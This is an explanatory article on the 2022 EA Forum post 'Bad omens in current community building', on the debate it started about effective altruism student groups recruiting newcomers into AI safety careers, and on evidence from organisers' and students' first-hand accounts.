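# "Bad Omens in Current Community Building" and the Dispute over Recruiting Students to AI Safety

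## What student groups were doing in 2022 and what the post claimed

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. It grew up around Oxford from about 2009. In its early years outsiders knew it mostly for a pledge to give a tenth of one's income to charity and for its enthusiasm for cheap, well-tested remedies such as malaria nets. Members devote much effort to cause prioritisation, or comparing problems such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence to decide which to work on. Many of them joined as students, through university groups. The people who run these groups and bring in new members are called community builders. They are often students themselves and are sometimes paid a salary.

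Theo Hawking posted *Bad omens in current community building* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 12 May 2022. Hawking argued that some of this work was going wrong because student groups were trying to convert newcomers instead of helping them think, and so were driving away people EA badly needed. The complaint was about EA as a whole, but it bears on AI safety, the research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe, because EA was then a common way into that field.

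EA took up AI largely because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry a great deal about anything that could end human history early, and many in EA came to think that AI systems more capable than people might do so. In July 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which trains and supports student groups, asked senior staff and donors how the movement should divide its resources. On average, the 33 who replied wanted 54.3% to go to AI, pandemics and other long-term causes, and 23.5% to global health and animal welfare. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since 2025 Coefficient Giving), described the effect on recruitment. Zabel thought most people working on longtermist projects had come to them through EA-style philosophical reasoning. She considered this a rather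 roundabout way to recruit, since most people don't need philosophy to want to prevent human extinction.

In 2021, when it advertised for full-time "Campus Specialists", CEA set out its case for spending money on students. It argued that university is the last time most people seriously consider so many careers, and that the top universities bring many talented people together. It assumed that a good specialist would help ten people a year into high-impact careers, each adding $2 million of value a year for 40 years. At a discount rate of 20%, one year's recruits would be worth around $80 million in present value, though CEA added that allowing for what they would have done anyway would reduce that figure several-fold. The number of recruits was the input an organiser could most easily see and change.

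CEA also had evidence from Open Philanthropy, which had surveyed 217 people whose careers it expected to be especially valuable from a longtermist point of view. On average they had first heard of EA, or of similar ideas, at about college age, and they listed local groups more often than anything else among the things that had helped them most. The university groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact from groups of every kind. But EA groups as a whole received only 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA sources, according to Bergal and Zabel, and most of that went to student groups. Because Open Philanthropy chose people it already thought were on promising paths, the survey was unlikely to include someone who went to one talk, disliked it and never came back.

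The sums were large for student societies. CEA offered a specialist with no work experience $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States, and suggested that the founder of a campus centre could manage a multi-million dollar budget within three years. CEA later closed the programme. Between 2022 and 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million in grants to student organisers of groups focused on EA, longtermism, rationality or particular causes.

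### From the freshers' fair to a career plan

A student might first meet the group at a freshers' fair, where societies sign people up at the start of the university year. EA groups often gave away books there. Next came an introductory talk, and then a discussion course called the introductory fellowship, which was the main way groups gained members. *Starting an EA uni group is simple and effective*, a guide for new organisers, describes a common format: three to five students and a facilitator, with an hour or two of reading or exercises and an hour of discussion each week for eight weeks. Students usually applied for a place, though groups did not have to be selective.

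Organisers rarely had to write the course themselves. *A collection of resources for intro fellowship organisers* lists ready-made curricula with facilitator guides, including a nine-week one from Harvard that many other groups had used. CEA encouraged this sharing. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, McCurdy explained that one purpose of CEA's University Group Accelerator Program was to align new groups on current best practices. So students at quite different universities could take much the same course.

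Organisers also invited newcomers to talk one to one. *One-on-ones* stresses making people feel welcome, because an uncomfortable experience may put them off, and tells organisers not to hold these talks until they can easily answer common questions. It also recommends an Oxford group's manual for the whole process, starting with "finding leads".

After the course, some groups held a retreat. *We Ran a "Next Steps" Retreat for Intro Fellows* describes one meant to help students think through their uncertainties about careers, choose what to do next and feel more ambitious. It reports that inviting professionals from EA organisations to speak made such careers seem less strange and more attainable. Students could also get career advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity named after the number of hours in a working life, which published guides, ran a job board and advised some applicants individually.

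### What Hawking objected to

Hawking began by claiming that some of this outreach, especially in student groups, was driving away very able people. Hawking attributed this to organisers aiming for something close to the number of highly engaged EAs (HEAs), people whose major decisions, such as choice of career, EA has strongly shaped. The label was also supposed to cover good reasoning, but career plans are much easier to count. Hawking invoked Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The people who set the movement's strategy had pictured a larger EA that also had good epistemics, meaning sound habits of forming, testing and revising beliefs, but a second-year student who got the strategy third-hand heard only that there should be more HEAs by the summer.

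Hawking then argued that the people who leave are often the ones EA most needs, because those with a talent for working out what matters tend to pick holes in arguments before they accept them. Hawking illustrated this with two invented students, a sceptic called Alice and an eager recruit called Bob. The post says the right balance between depth and breadth is unclear, and it doesn't ask groups to give up depth for breadth. It does say that a focus on counting HEAs would miss the opportunities that are hard to count.

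Three practices drew most of the criticism. One was reading prepared scripts to introduce EA. In the comments on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, one reply linked to a ready-to-use talk transcript from the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, and to another set of slides with a suggested script. The reply acknowledged that both came with some encouragement to adapt them. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with a standard talk, since a local chapter of a climate lobby might well use one from its national office. That seems a fair defence of scripted lectures, but a weaker one of scripts in small-group discussions, where a further reply said organisers also used them.

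Hawking also disliked organisers' habit of using a contact database (a CRM) to record, without asking, what students had told them. Several organisers were puzzled by this objection. A commenter who had run recruitment for a sorority said that sororities keep the same records under names like "Potential New Member Sheet". But the commenter now worked with a group that asks people's permission before taking notes, and the lack of permission was a large part of Hawking's objection.

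Another concern was the inexperience of the organisers, some of whom had known about EA for less than ten months. CEA's own accelerator programme asked that at least one organiser of a new group should have spent 25 hours engaging with EA ideas, slightly more than the 16 to 24 hours that a fellowship in the common format takes. A member of the programme's staff replied to critics in the comments that 25 hours was a minimum, that CEA also screened groups in other ways, and that some really great organisers had come straight from an introductory fellowship. Both sides more or less agreed that some organisers had little experience, but they disagreed about how much harm this did.

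### Persuading and explaining

Hawking thought these practices reflected a general attitude of persuading people when organisers should be explaining things to them. Explaining means giving students useful tools and important questions, and leaving them to figure out how they can do the most good. An organiser who is trying to persuade has already settled on the answer, and uses the conversation to bring the student round to it and into a certain career.

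In the post's best-remembered example, a community builder admitted to Hawking that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, or into someone with another job that seemed important, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. This is one hedged remark by an unnamed person about a hypothetical case, so it doesn't establish what groups did. It does show why a student might be wary. If the organiser has already settled on the conclusion, the student can't easily tell whether an invitation to raise objections is sincere.

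One commenter doubted that the distinction mattered so much. EA makes moral claims, the commenter argued, and someone who says that something has horrific effects but that you needn't change your mind about it sounds as if they don't believe it themselves. This commenter would rather hear "I want to persuade you" followed by the argument, and thought groups needed to persuade better, by having answers when someone challenged an assumption. Another reader agreed but still disliked hearing unrequested arguments about what was good or bad from near-strangers, and said that strong moral claims at a freshers' fair felt like missionary work. These positions are closer than they look, because a group could openly argue for a view and still deal properly with objections, which would remove most of what Hawking complained about.

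### How much of it was about AI

The post mentions AI often, but nearly always as an example. The practices Hawking listed, and the target of producing HEAs, belonged to general EA groups. Hawking partly exempted AI safety from the criticism, which is a little surprising given how prominent it became in later criticism. Hawking conceded that it broadly makes sense for AI safety to seek highly engaged people, since one person who actually works on the problem is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think it sounds important but don't change what they do. Hawking was much less sure that one EA in government policy was worth more than a hundred civil servants who had seriously considered the ideas and would take a phone call.

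The exemption does not cover careless recruiting. Hawking claimed that a few AI safety researchers account for much of the field's impact and that all of them have unusually good epistemics, so a group that sacrifices good epistemics to recruit more people risks "trading the best for the worst". The argument is strong if the premise is right, but Hawking gave no evidence for the premise.

To show whom EA was short of, Hawking used the survey of leaders from 2019 and listed, in order:

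1. government and policy experts
2. management
3. the ability to work out what matters most and set priorities
4. skills for founding organisations
5. one-to-one social skills and emotional intelligence
6. technical expertise in machine learning and AI

A commenter noted that the survey was nearly three years old and that the gaps might have changed, but did not think this mattered much to the argument. The leaders had been asked about the next five years, so in May 2022 their forecast still had two years left. The sample size is a bigger concern, since CEA had 33 replies and warned against reading them as a consensus. The list also ranks skills rather than causes. AI work needs policy experts and managers too, so the five skills ranked above technical AI expertise don't show that the leaders thought AI mattered less than other problems.

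### The advice and its reception

Hawking told community builders to stop thinking in terms of producing HEAs, and told senior people in the movement to coach and monitor organisers who produced many of them, and to be more suspicious the higher the number. Hawking advised organisers to consider what kinds of people a new activity would put off before starting it, and to ask a few friends outside EA what they thought of it. Groups were to drop any practice that many people would find creepy if they learned of it. Hawking also wanted organisers to seek feedback from students who had left the fellowship, perhaps in exchange for pizza, and suggested a "red team", an organisation that would look for faults in the plans of CEA, Open Philanthropy and individual groups.

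Hawking's last main recommendation was that a group must not offer things people want, such as friendship, in return for taking on its identity and values. Free pizza for coming to a discussion is fine. But if students feel that they will get respect and friends only by saying that AI safety is a big deal, some of them will say it for that reason. The group then can't tell who was convinced, so it loses a good way of finding out whether its arguments are any good. Hawking admitted to not knowing what constraints organisers worked under, and predicted that following all this advice to the letter would "only sort of help".

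EA Forum's page *Criticism of the effective altruism community* lists the post with 132 comments and 595 points, a score based on readers' votes. A widely read attack on free spending in EA, published a month earlier, has 562 points. Votes only loosely indicate agreement, and one commenter upvoted the post while being "about 50⁄50" on its specific points. But organisers did read it. One reader knew of at least one recruiting effort that had cited it internally as a description of something to avoid. In June 2026, a commenter still linked to it under *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, which blames growth-focused community building for making EA less truth-seeking.

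## The argument that recruitment targets filter out sceptics

Hawking's main worry was a selection effect, in which a group's make-up changes because of who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Organisers could be honest, give every newcomer the same talk, and still end up with a group whose members accept arguments more readily than the average student. Hawking called the model speculative and had seen only "little traces" of the damage it predicts, so it is best treated as a hypothesis whose assumptions need checking.

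### Alice and Bob

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes two invented students, Alice and Bob, in the opening session of an introductory fellowship. Alice has already talked to communists, the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts. She expects people with a strange new view of the world to have arguments she can't answer, because she is an undergraduate and they got theirs from professors. Failing to refute an argument on the spot therefore gives her little reason to believe it. She also knows about Pascal's mugging, in which someone talks you into giving something up by promising an enormous reward that is very unlikely to arrive. She isn't sure whether EA is like that, and she suspends judgement. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her, don't really answer, and keep relying on the same assumptions.

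Bob came to university feeling aimless and secretly wants someone to tell him what to do with his life. The arguments amaze him. He isn't sure how he would find out if they were wrong, and he rather wants them to be right, because then he would have important work and a close group of friends who share his goals.

The post describes Alice only as "unimpressed". For the argument to work, she has to leave, or at least drift to the edge of the group, and the organiser has to let her. A recruitment target gives the organiser a reason to let her go. Suppose CEA has hired the organiser in the hope of getting ten more HEAs. An hour talking to Bob about becoming a community builder may well produce one, while an hour with Alice on the philosophical basis of the duty to rescue people probably won't. Hawking granted that choosing Bob might be right in any single case. But organisers at many universities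 face the same choice and have the same reason to prefer Bob, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

Bob may then become an organiser, and since the approach worked on him, he is likely to use it on others. Hawking imagined an approach that produces ten HEAs a year, two of whom can become organisers. Even if every organiser stops after one year, the number of organisers doubles annually, and in the sixth year 32 of them bring in 320 HEAs. By then, much of the movement consists of people who responded well to that approach.

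Meanwhile, nobody finds out what Alice thought. Hawking pointed out that people who come to one talk and never return don't usually explain why, and that if an organiser asks, they may give a vague answer to end the conversation. The organiser hears even less from a student who stayed away because a friend said EA was a cult. The number of HEAs can therefore rise every year without organisers seeing how many people were put off.

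The weakest part of this argument may be its claim that targets cause the filtering. A reply from the Global Challenges Project suggested that lack of time is the main reason organisers talk to people who already agree. If so, organisers would keep doing this even if CEA stopped counting HEAs.

### How fast sceptics could disappear

Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the effect could be. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers are sceptics like Alice. If 10% of the sceptics stay and 20% of the others do, the group gains 2 sceptics and 16 others, so sceptics fall from 20% of newcomers to 11% of members. If the next intake resembles the membership, perhaps because members bring their friends, the same retention rates reduce sceptics to 6% of those who stay. Each round halves the ratio of sceptics to others, from 1:4 to 1:8 and then 1:16.

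| Illustration | First intake | Members after one round | New members after two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of sceptics and 20% of others stay; next intake mirrors the members | 20% sceptics | 11% | 6% |
| Same rates, but every intake is 20% sceptics | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 20% of sceptics and 10% of others stay; next intake mirrors the members | 20% | 33% | 50% |

The argument depends on whether sceptics stay at a lower rate than other recruits, and Hawking had no figures for either rate. If sceptics were more likely to stay, the same arithmetic would increase their share of the group.

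The compounding also assumes that each intake contains a smaller share of sceptics than the last, but new sceptics arrive at the university every autumn. If each intake is 20% sceptics whatever the members are like, their share of new members drops to 11% and stays there. Hawking had some reason to expect worse, because organisers come from the membership. If two of the 18 members are chosen at random to run the group next year, there is a 78% chance that neither is a sceptic, even before anyone shows a preference for enthusiasts. Two enthusiasts in charge may be less patient with sceptics, and then fewer than 10% of sceptics would stay.

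Hawking thought that rapid growth would make all this worse. In a group that doubles every year, half the members have less than a year's experience even if nobody leaves. If a third of the members graduate each year, a group that doubles is two-thirds new, and a group that stays the same size is one-third new. Hawking argued that new organisers tend to misread the movement's goals in the same ways, so a fast-growing group has many people making the same mistakes and few members who have made them before and remember it.

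AI safety research has grown much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year in full-time-equivalent staff and 24% in organisations. If nobody left, 21% growth would mean that about 17% of staff had joined within the past year. Many of them will have studied the subject beforehand, so inexperience is probably a bigger problem in student groups than in the research field they recruit for.

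### Why sceptics might leave

One commenter called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and proposed two other characters, Cindy and Dennis. In this version, the smart, independent sceptic likes EA, and the aimless believer goes to another table at the freshers' fair. The commenter added that organisers might lose talented recruits by working hard to stop people thinking EA was a cult. These stories are as easy to invent as Hawking's, and they correspond to the bottom row of the table. Hawking's version does have a specific mechanism in its favour, since it is easy to see why someone who raises an objection and gets no answer would lose interest. That is a reason to think some sceptics leave, but it doesn't show whether they leave more often than other people, most of whom also drop out of student societies.

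Sceptics might also leave for reasons that have little to do with recruiting methods. One commenter thought people like Alice were often entrepreneurial and "not usually 'joiners'", and was content for them to use EA's ideas in their work without calling themselves EAs. Another suspected that groups lose more top people because they overlap little with those people's other interests than because they seem manipulative, and recommended more discussion of actual problems in AI safety or policy. If Alice would have left any student society by Christmas, a gentler introductory talk won't keep her. Hawking's argument therefore depends on how much of the gap in retention the group causes and could change.

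The reader who wanted groups to "persuade better" took the scene with Alice as evidence. Nothing in it suggests that Alice would have minded hearing a case for EA, but she had an objection that the facilitators couldn't answer. On this reading, a neutral explanation would have failed too, because she would have raised the same objection and they would again have thanked her without answering it. This seems right about the scene as Hawking wrote it, but it fits less well with the objection to reading from scripts, which is that people are repelled when they feel someone is working on them.

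A facilitator need not be an expert to answer Alice. A commenter who was particularly worried about her case said a facilitator could point her to an earlier discussion of the objection, tell her a later session covers it, or admit to not knowing and ask her to say more. Another, who had led Bible study groups, suggested having two people run each session, one to argue for EA and the other to moderate and sometimes stop the first from talking. This commenter had found it hard to allow disagreement while keeping to the topic and pointing out the best answers. That difficulty may explain cases like Alice's more often than a wish to convert people does.

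Some people had been encouraging organisers to develop their own detailed views on subjects such as AI safety, partly so that they could explain those subjects more accurately. Hawking welcomed this but thought it insufficient, since someone who understands AI safety very well can still put people off in other ways. That's true in general, but in Alice's case the facilitators mostly needed to know the subject better.

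### What the people who stay believe

Persuasion might drive people away, and it might also leave those who stay with beliefs they can't defend. The comments on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* tend to treat these as one problem, but either can happen without the other. A warm and fluent organiser might lose hardly anyone and still send many members into careers they couldn't justify to a critic. A blunt organiser might lose half the group, while those who stayed argued over every premise and came to understand the case well. You have to talk to people who left to learn about departures, but you could test current members' beliefs by asking them to give the best objection to their own view and then reply to it.

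Better persuasion would more clearly help with people leaving than with people believing things for weak reasons. If a facilitator gives Alice a good answer and Bob understands it, both gain. But Bob may notice only that the facilitator had an answer, and become more confident without being any better able to judge it. He was already accepting claims partly because the organisers kept mentioning top researchers.

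To address this problem, one commenter proposed that some reading groups could become working groups, in which students practise reaching their own conclusions, for instance by fact-checking articles from inside and outside EA. The research need not be new, since the aim is practice. Another commenter had suggested a similar series of "deep dives" to their own group, but found people unreceptive because of the time it would take and its "boringness". An activity that would probably improve members' reasoning might therefore also shrink the group, which gives an organiser with an HEA target a reason to drop it.

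### Engagement, competence and clear thinking

Another objection to HEA counts, from a commenter called Linch, was that they measure only commitment. Linch thought the people who achieve most within EA have both high commitment and high competence, so a group that selects on commitment alone is at best neutral about competence and at worst selects against it. Thomas Kwa likewise argued that community builders shouldn't focus mainly on maximising the number of highly engaged people. Kwa agreed that such people are much more valuable, but said impact also depends heavily on talent and on other things unrelated to engagement.

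These objections are milder than Hawking's. If talent is unrelated to engagement, counting HEAs wastes some effort, but the people recruited are no worse than average. Hawking's argument requires that people who get engaged quickly are, on average, worse at questioning what they hear. Linch had recently talked to organisers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Penn and Columbia, and said they were usually well aware of the difference and described their targets in terms of good research, jobs and ambitious projects. Linch added that at a university like MIT, even students well below the average are not stupid. But able students may still be unwilling to argue with the facilitator, and Linch acknowledged that organisers might care about other things when talking to other people.

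Aaron Gertler thought that EA's leaders already wanted more people like Alice. He had seen discussions of more than 100 candidates for jobs or funding, in which people usually focused on how the candidate thinks, with commitment to EA more of an afterthought. This is useful first-hand evidence about hiring, but it is consistent with Hawking's account, since the Goodhart argument already assumes that the people at the top want good reasoners. Gertler accepted that a group's strategy might not achieve what its leaders want, and that commitment is easier to measure than good thinking.

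Another commenter then asked whether leaders were equally strict when they hired community builders. In about five cases the commenter knew of, familiarity with EA, friendliness and productivity had seemed to count for more. Gertler partly conceded the point and described three hypothetical job applicants, including a new Alice and Bob. The new Alice scores five out of five for epistemics and three for friendliness, and the new Bob scores the reverse. Gertler could imagine Bob getting a job starting a new group, though many people in community building would prefer Alice. The concession is important because the person who starts a group has more influence than most over who joins it.

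People also disagreed about whether EA had a problem at all. One commenter thought that EA's members reasoned well even by the standards of the people it recruits from, which would be surprising if it had been filtering out good reasoners. A reply suggested that EA's ideas might attract careful thinkers strongly while some of its practices repel them a little. The invented numbers are consistent with both comments. Suppose that 10% of a university's students are sceptics, and that they are a bit more than twice as likely as other students to come to an EA talk, so that they make up 20% of the newcomers. After the group has lost sceptics at the higher rate, they make up 11% of its members. Because this is slightly more than their share of the student body, comparing the two would suggest that there is no problem. But the share of sceptics was ten percentage points higher among newcomers than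 in the student body, and is only about one point higher among members, so the group has lost roughly nine-tenths of the advantage that EA's ideas gave it.

The same reply described how a group could cause this while trying to do the opposite. Organisers who value good reasoning need a way to judge it, and an easy one is to see whether they find a newcomer's arguments convincing, which rewards newcomers for agreeing with them.

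Measuring something other than recruitment might help. One commenter observed that a sports team can't survive on team spirit alone, and wanted student groups to compete in ways that are hard to fake, such as forecasting contests or projects whose benefits an impartial outsider would judge. *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?*, published after the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX came to light, argues that social movements tend to overvalue their own growth. It calls for public numerical goals for community-building projects and public estimates of what they achieved. The estimates are the valuable part, because goals for recruits alone would make Hawking's problem worse. They would be hardest to produce in AI safety. Joe Collman, replying to a commenter who hoped that excellent work would answer EA's critics, pointed out that AI safety researchers get little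 meaningful feedback on the most important issues, and warned against encouraging them to aim for results that merely look impressive.

### If AI safety comes first

Hawking gave three reasons to think that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of gaining more researchers, even for someone who cares mainly about AI safety. The first was that the best researchers all have unusually good epistemics. One commenter similarly suspected that people who immediately come up with a sensible response to an introductory argument are the ones likely to make progress in the field. Finding holes in arguments is very likely a useful skill in a field with so few settled results.

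Hawking also argued that EA is probably wrong about something significant, either in its choice of causes or in how it approaches them, because most groups in history have been, including scientists who badly wanted the truth. Driving away the people who could spot the error would then be very harmful. Hawking added that these people might not offer their criticisms from outside. Some people with useful criticisms had no interest in writing them up, even for money, because organisers had ignored them early on and they no longer cared much about EA.

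The remaining reason was that the harm would be hard to see. Hawking asked readers to imagine a world in which student groups do select against valuable traits, and to consider whether it would look much different from the actual one. If it wouldn't, the lack of visible damage is only weak evidence that there isn't any, and it is worth some effort to find out. This is a good argument for contacting people who left, but a weaker one for changing how groups recruit, because it would be just as hard to see the harm from the opposite mistake, where organisers are so anxious not to seem pushy that capable students never learn what they could do.

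A commenter defended fast growth, especially for people with short AI timelines, who expect very powerful AI within a few years. A researcher who is ready in ten years can't help with a problem that must be solved in five. The commenter conceded that growth might attract the wrong people, and suggested that the aim should then perhaps be to double the number of top AI safety researchers every 18 months instead of doubling the number of HEAs every 12. Over three years, the first plan would multiply top researchers by four, and the second would multiply HEAs by eight. The second, faster plan still produces more top researchers unless their share among HEAs falls by more than half. In the illustration, one round of recruiting cuts the share of sceptics by a little less than half, and two rounds cut it by about 70%. If top researchers are mostly sceptics, as Hawking believed, the faster plan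 stays ahead after one round but falls behind after two.

Short timelines also mean the effect has fewer generations of organisers over which to compound, which strengthens the case for speed. But they leave less time to discover that a popular line of research is a dead end, which Hawking was relying on people like Alice to notice.

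## First-hand accounts from students and organisers

Alice, Hawking's invented sceptic, has a lot in common with a real student, a friend of Hawking's who took an introductory fellowship at another university. In the first session the organisers laid out their basic arguments and invited criticism, so he offered some. He told Hawking that the organisers were grateful but had no satisfying reply, and that they kept building on the claims he had disputed without returning to his objection. He later described something as "too EA", by which he meant, more or less, that it seems to let you choose while pushing you in a particular direction.

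*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes four of Hawking's friends, only one of whom had taken a course. Another went to a single introductory talk and got the impression that she couldn't half-join, so she didn't join. She now has a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, and when she faces a big ethical question she often asks herself what an EA would do. A third, who works on Bayesian statistics, freely calls EA a cult, although he had never been to an EA event as far as Hawking knew. The fourth had just started work in a field EA cares about, in a city full of EAs, but she had never come across an event in her area and nobody had pushed her to get involved.

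Hawking had known about EA for years before arriving at university. The local group advertised walks with a committee member, who would talk about EA and give career advice. Hawking thought the group was trying too hard and was reminded of student religious groups. Other students then said confidently that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income, and Hawking stayed away. Some older EAs, who never tried to convince Hawking of anything, eventually made the ideas attractive.

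Apart from Hawking's own, these stories are second-hand, and Hawking chose them to illustrate a complaint. Some don't illustrate it well. Aaron Gertler and another commenter counted the woman who went to one talk as a success for EA, which seems right, since she does the work and uses the ideas. The story of the unanswered objection has better support. A commenter in their fifties, partway through an introductory programme, had asked how EA chooses which charities to recommend and got "no traction or explanation". A former organiser who had led fellowships worried that they had been the sort of facilitator who never returns to a disputed assumption.

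### The freshers' fair and the free books

An organiser who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 described a freshers' fair where an affiliated table about a single problem stood just past the EA one, so the people there could hear what passers-by said after leaving it. They overheard about ten groups of three say they thought EA was a cult. The organiser guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people had passed through, which would make this 1–1.5% of them. That percentage doesn't mean much, because many in the crowd may never have stopped at the EA table and others could have said the same thing out of earshot. The share among people who talked to the group may well have been higher.

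Another commenter was reluctant to conclude much from "a few 18 year olds" at a stall, and wanted to hear from capable people who shared some of EA's goals but had decided not to join after thinking hard about it. The organiser replied that many Cambridge students go on to be influential, and that many of those overheard seemed to have come across EA before, though it was too late to check. If they had, the group's reputation is more to blame than anything its members said that day.

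The organiser also asked some friends of friends what bothered them. They said that EA membership seemed all or nothing, and that the group gave away lots of books by longstanding members, which looked like doctrine. Someone had told EA London in 2018 that its free books were like free Bibles. A group in Boston lends its books instead. But one commenter had picked up more than 50 free books at college events, mostly on politics, economics and philosophy, and didn't think EA was unusual. A donor in their late thirties, who was looking for a more effective career, listed the free books first among the things that had worked well.

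Sarah, a data scientist in her thirties, suspected that people who complained about books or donations were giving convenient reasons for a feeling that had other causes. She had heard of EA from her partner about three years earlier, and found Hawking's post while reading about EA before an online introductory course. She thought recruiting students so heavily could look "a bit predatory" and produced a community in which everyone had read the same things. She also asked whether EA still cared about anything other than AI safety. She agreed that AI safety deserved attention, but the fervour looked like hype to her, and in such a uniform community it made her suspect groupthink.

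Sarah said that not all of these impressions were true, and pointed out that the 80,000 Hours job board listed work on many other problems. Her comment is good evidence of how the recruiting looked to a sympathetic outsider with skills EA wanted, but not of what happened inside student groups. About two and a half years later, a reader with a similar background wrote that most of her points still applied. Academics have had similar suspicions. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares their former distrust of AI safety to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to their religion.

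### What organisers said

James, from the Global Challenges Project, agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice but disagreed about the cause of the problems. In his experience, student groups were small and "somewhat chaotically run", and so not very good at optimising for anything. Most leaders had several hours a week for EA on top of their degrees. They didn't seem to him to be trying very hard to produce highly engaged EAs, though he asked to hear from anyone who had seen otherwise. He therefore wanted to give groups more resources so that organisers would have time for people who disagree, whereas Hawking wanted senior people to watch the most productive organisers more closely.

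James had some stake in this answer because his organisation existed to support student groups, but he also criticised his own outreach. When he was new to EA, he had promoted it fervently and argued unconvincingly with people who disagreed, and he thought he had done "a pretty bad job". He now advised organisers that it isn't their job to make anyone an EA. Another commenter had talked to organisers who knew about the problems Hawking described but found it too awkward to tell their friends that they were doing harm. This might explain why a practice continues in groups where several people dislike it.

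The former sorority recruiter, who had about five years in community organising, was the most experienced person to comment on scripts and contact records. Contact records were standard in that work, as were scripted one-to-one talks, asking new members to lead and counting recruits. The commenter thought EA was using proven methods badly, and admitted that the methods were "sales-y" in any case. The commenter's current group asks people for permission to take notes, explaining that it would like to introduce them to members they have something in common with. An EA group would probably lose nothing by doing the same.

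Another commenter at first thought that keeping contact records was obviously sensible. They then realised that the leaders of their own student group had apparently never kept any, and that it would have been a bit creepy if they had. They still came down in favour of records, because students graduate and a group can easily collapse when its leaders go. This does not address the objection of Hawking's friend, who said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech someone else had written.

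Some commenters thought people would distrust a movement like EA whatever it did. Gertler started Yale's EA group in 2014 with no connection to the wider movement and with messaging he came up with himself, and people still suspected that the donations were a scam. Another commenter thought that people who are creeped out by free books and career advice are basically correct that the group is giving them a lot because it wants a lot from them. This is a reasonable account of why people call EA a cult, but it doesn't help with the unanswered objection, since a group can ask a great deal of its members and still answer their questions.

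### Recruitment to AI safety at Columbia

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) gives the fullest account of how a student group recruited people to AI safety. Dave Banerjee had recently resigned as president of Columbia's EA group and left the movement, and people had asked him to share his concerns. He warned that he had written more aggressively than he intended, and that he knew about other groups only from talking to organisers at selective American universities. Hawking's post was among the criticisms that had changed his mind, so his interpretation is not independent of Hawking's, although he describes events he experienced himself.

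Banerjee took the introductory fellowship in the spring of his first year and loved it. When he asked the organisers how to get more involved, they told him about a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. He attended both within three months of joining. At the retreat, people discussed ideas he knew nothing about, and he mostly nodded. He knew that he shouldn't change his beliefs much after any one conversation, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. Soon afterwards he became president. Several months later, he concluded that he had been "duped".

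He thought retreats had this effect because a newcomer in an unfamiliar place doesn't want to stand out by disagreeing, and has no time to look up counterarguments before the next conversation. Anyone who checks the claims later has to overcome the confidence they gained at the retreat. One reader said this matched their own retreat almost disconcertingly well. Another had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops deliberately used a similarly intense atmosphere to make people willing to change their minds. Many of its staff were convinced that humanity faced serious risks, but this reader had never heard them discuss applying the techniques to AI safety. The reader was dismayed that student retreats were using the atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

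While he was president, Banerjee led a fellowship group of five students. In the last week he asked them which problem most needed solving. Two chose global health, one chose climate change and two chose AI safety. The two who chose AI safety had never studied or worked on AI, and he thought their choice was a sign that something had probably gone wrong. But he encouraged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and he didn't follow up with the other three.

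One commenter said that two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and suggested finding out whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words. Another asked whether people need a background in climate science before they can decide that climate change matters most. Banerjee answered that a newcomer needs less evidence to prioritise a cause that is already mainstream, but as the commenter pointed out, that means deferring to the rest of society instead of to EA. These are good objections. Banerjee's account of what he did next is better evidence than the figure, because he was reporting conduct that reflects badly on him. An organiser who helps only the students who chose AI safety will end up with a group that cares mostly about AI safety, even if the course hasn't changed anyone's mind.

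Banerjee thought this had happened on a larger scale. Newcomers who liked the early weeks on charities and animals, but not the later ones on extinction and AI, could come to feel that EA had no place for them. Those who stayed were rewarded socially for saying they cared about AI safety, and nobody asked them why, but once Banerjee had doubts, he had to justify himself. A commenter remembered a student who said they "should" believe that AI safety was the top priority but, when asked for their actual view, named mental health.

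Banerjee added that he probably overestimated how much facilitators matter, and that people mostly become highly engaged because their worldview was already close to EA's. This weakens the charge that fellowships manipulate students, but fits quite well with the idea that they filter for like-minded ones. Banerjee's own conversion at the retreat was still an example of persuasion.

Several commenters had seen experienced people behave differently. One said that senior EAs around San Francisco had pressed them to explain why they were worried about AI and to respond to counterarguments, while group leaders and other students tended to leave weak reasons unchallenged. That would place the problem in the student groups, where the recruiting happens.

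### Paying students to organise

Banerjee had received what he called "an outrageous amount of money" for running the group. He didn't think it had made him work harder, and he said most organisers came from wealthy families. He wanted funders to pay only students who needed the money, or to cut the rate to about $15 an hour. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for organisers offered undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, and proportionally less for part-time work. If full time means 2,000 hours a year, that is $22.50 to $40 an hour. Most of the organisers it funded worked 15 hours a week or less. A commenter from Haverford, a small American college, said students there earned $9 to $10 an hour for the few paid club posts.

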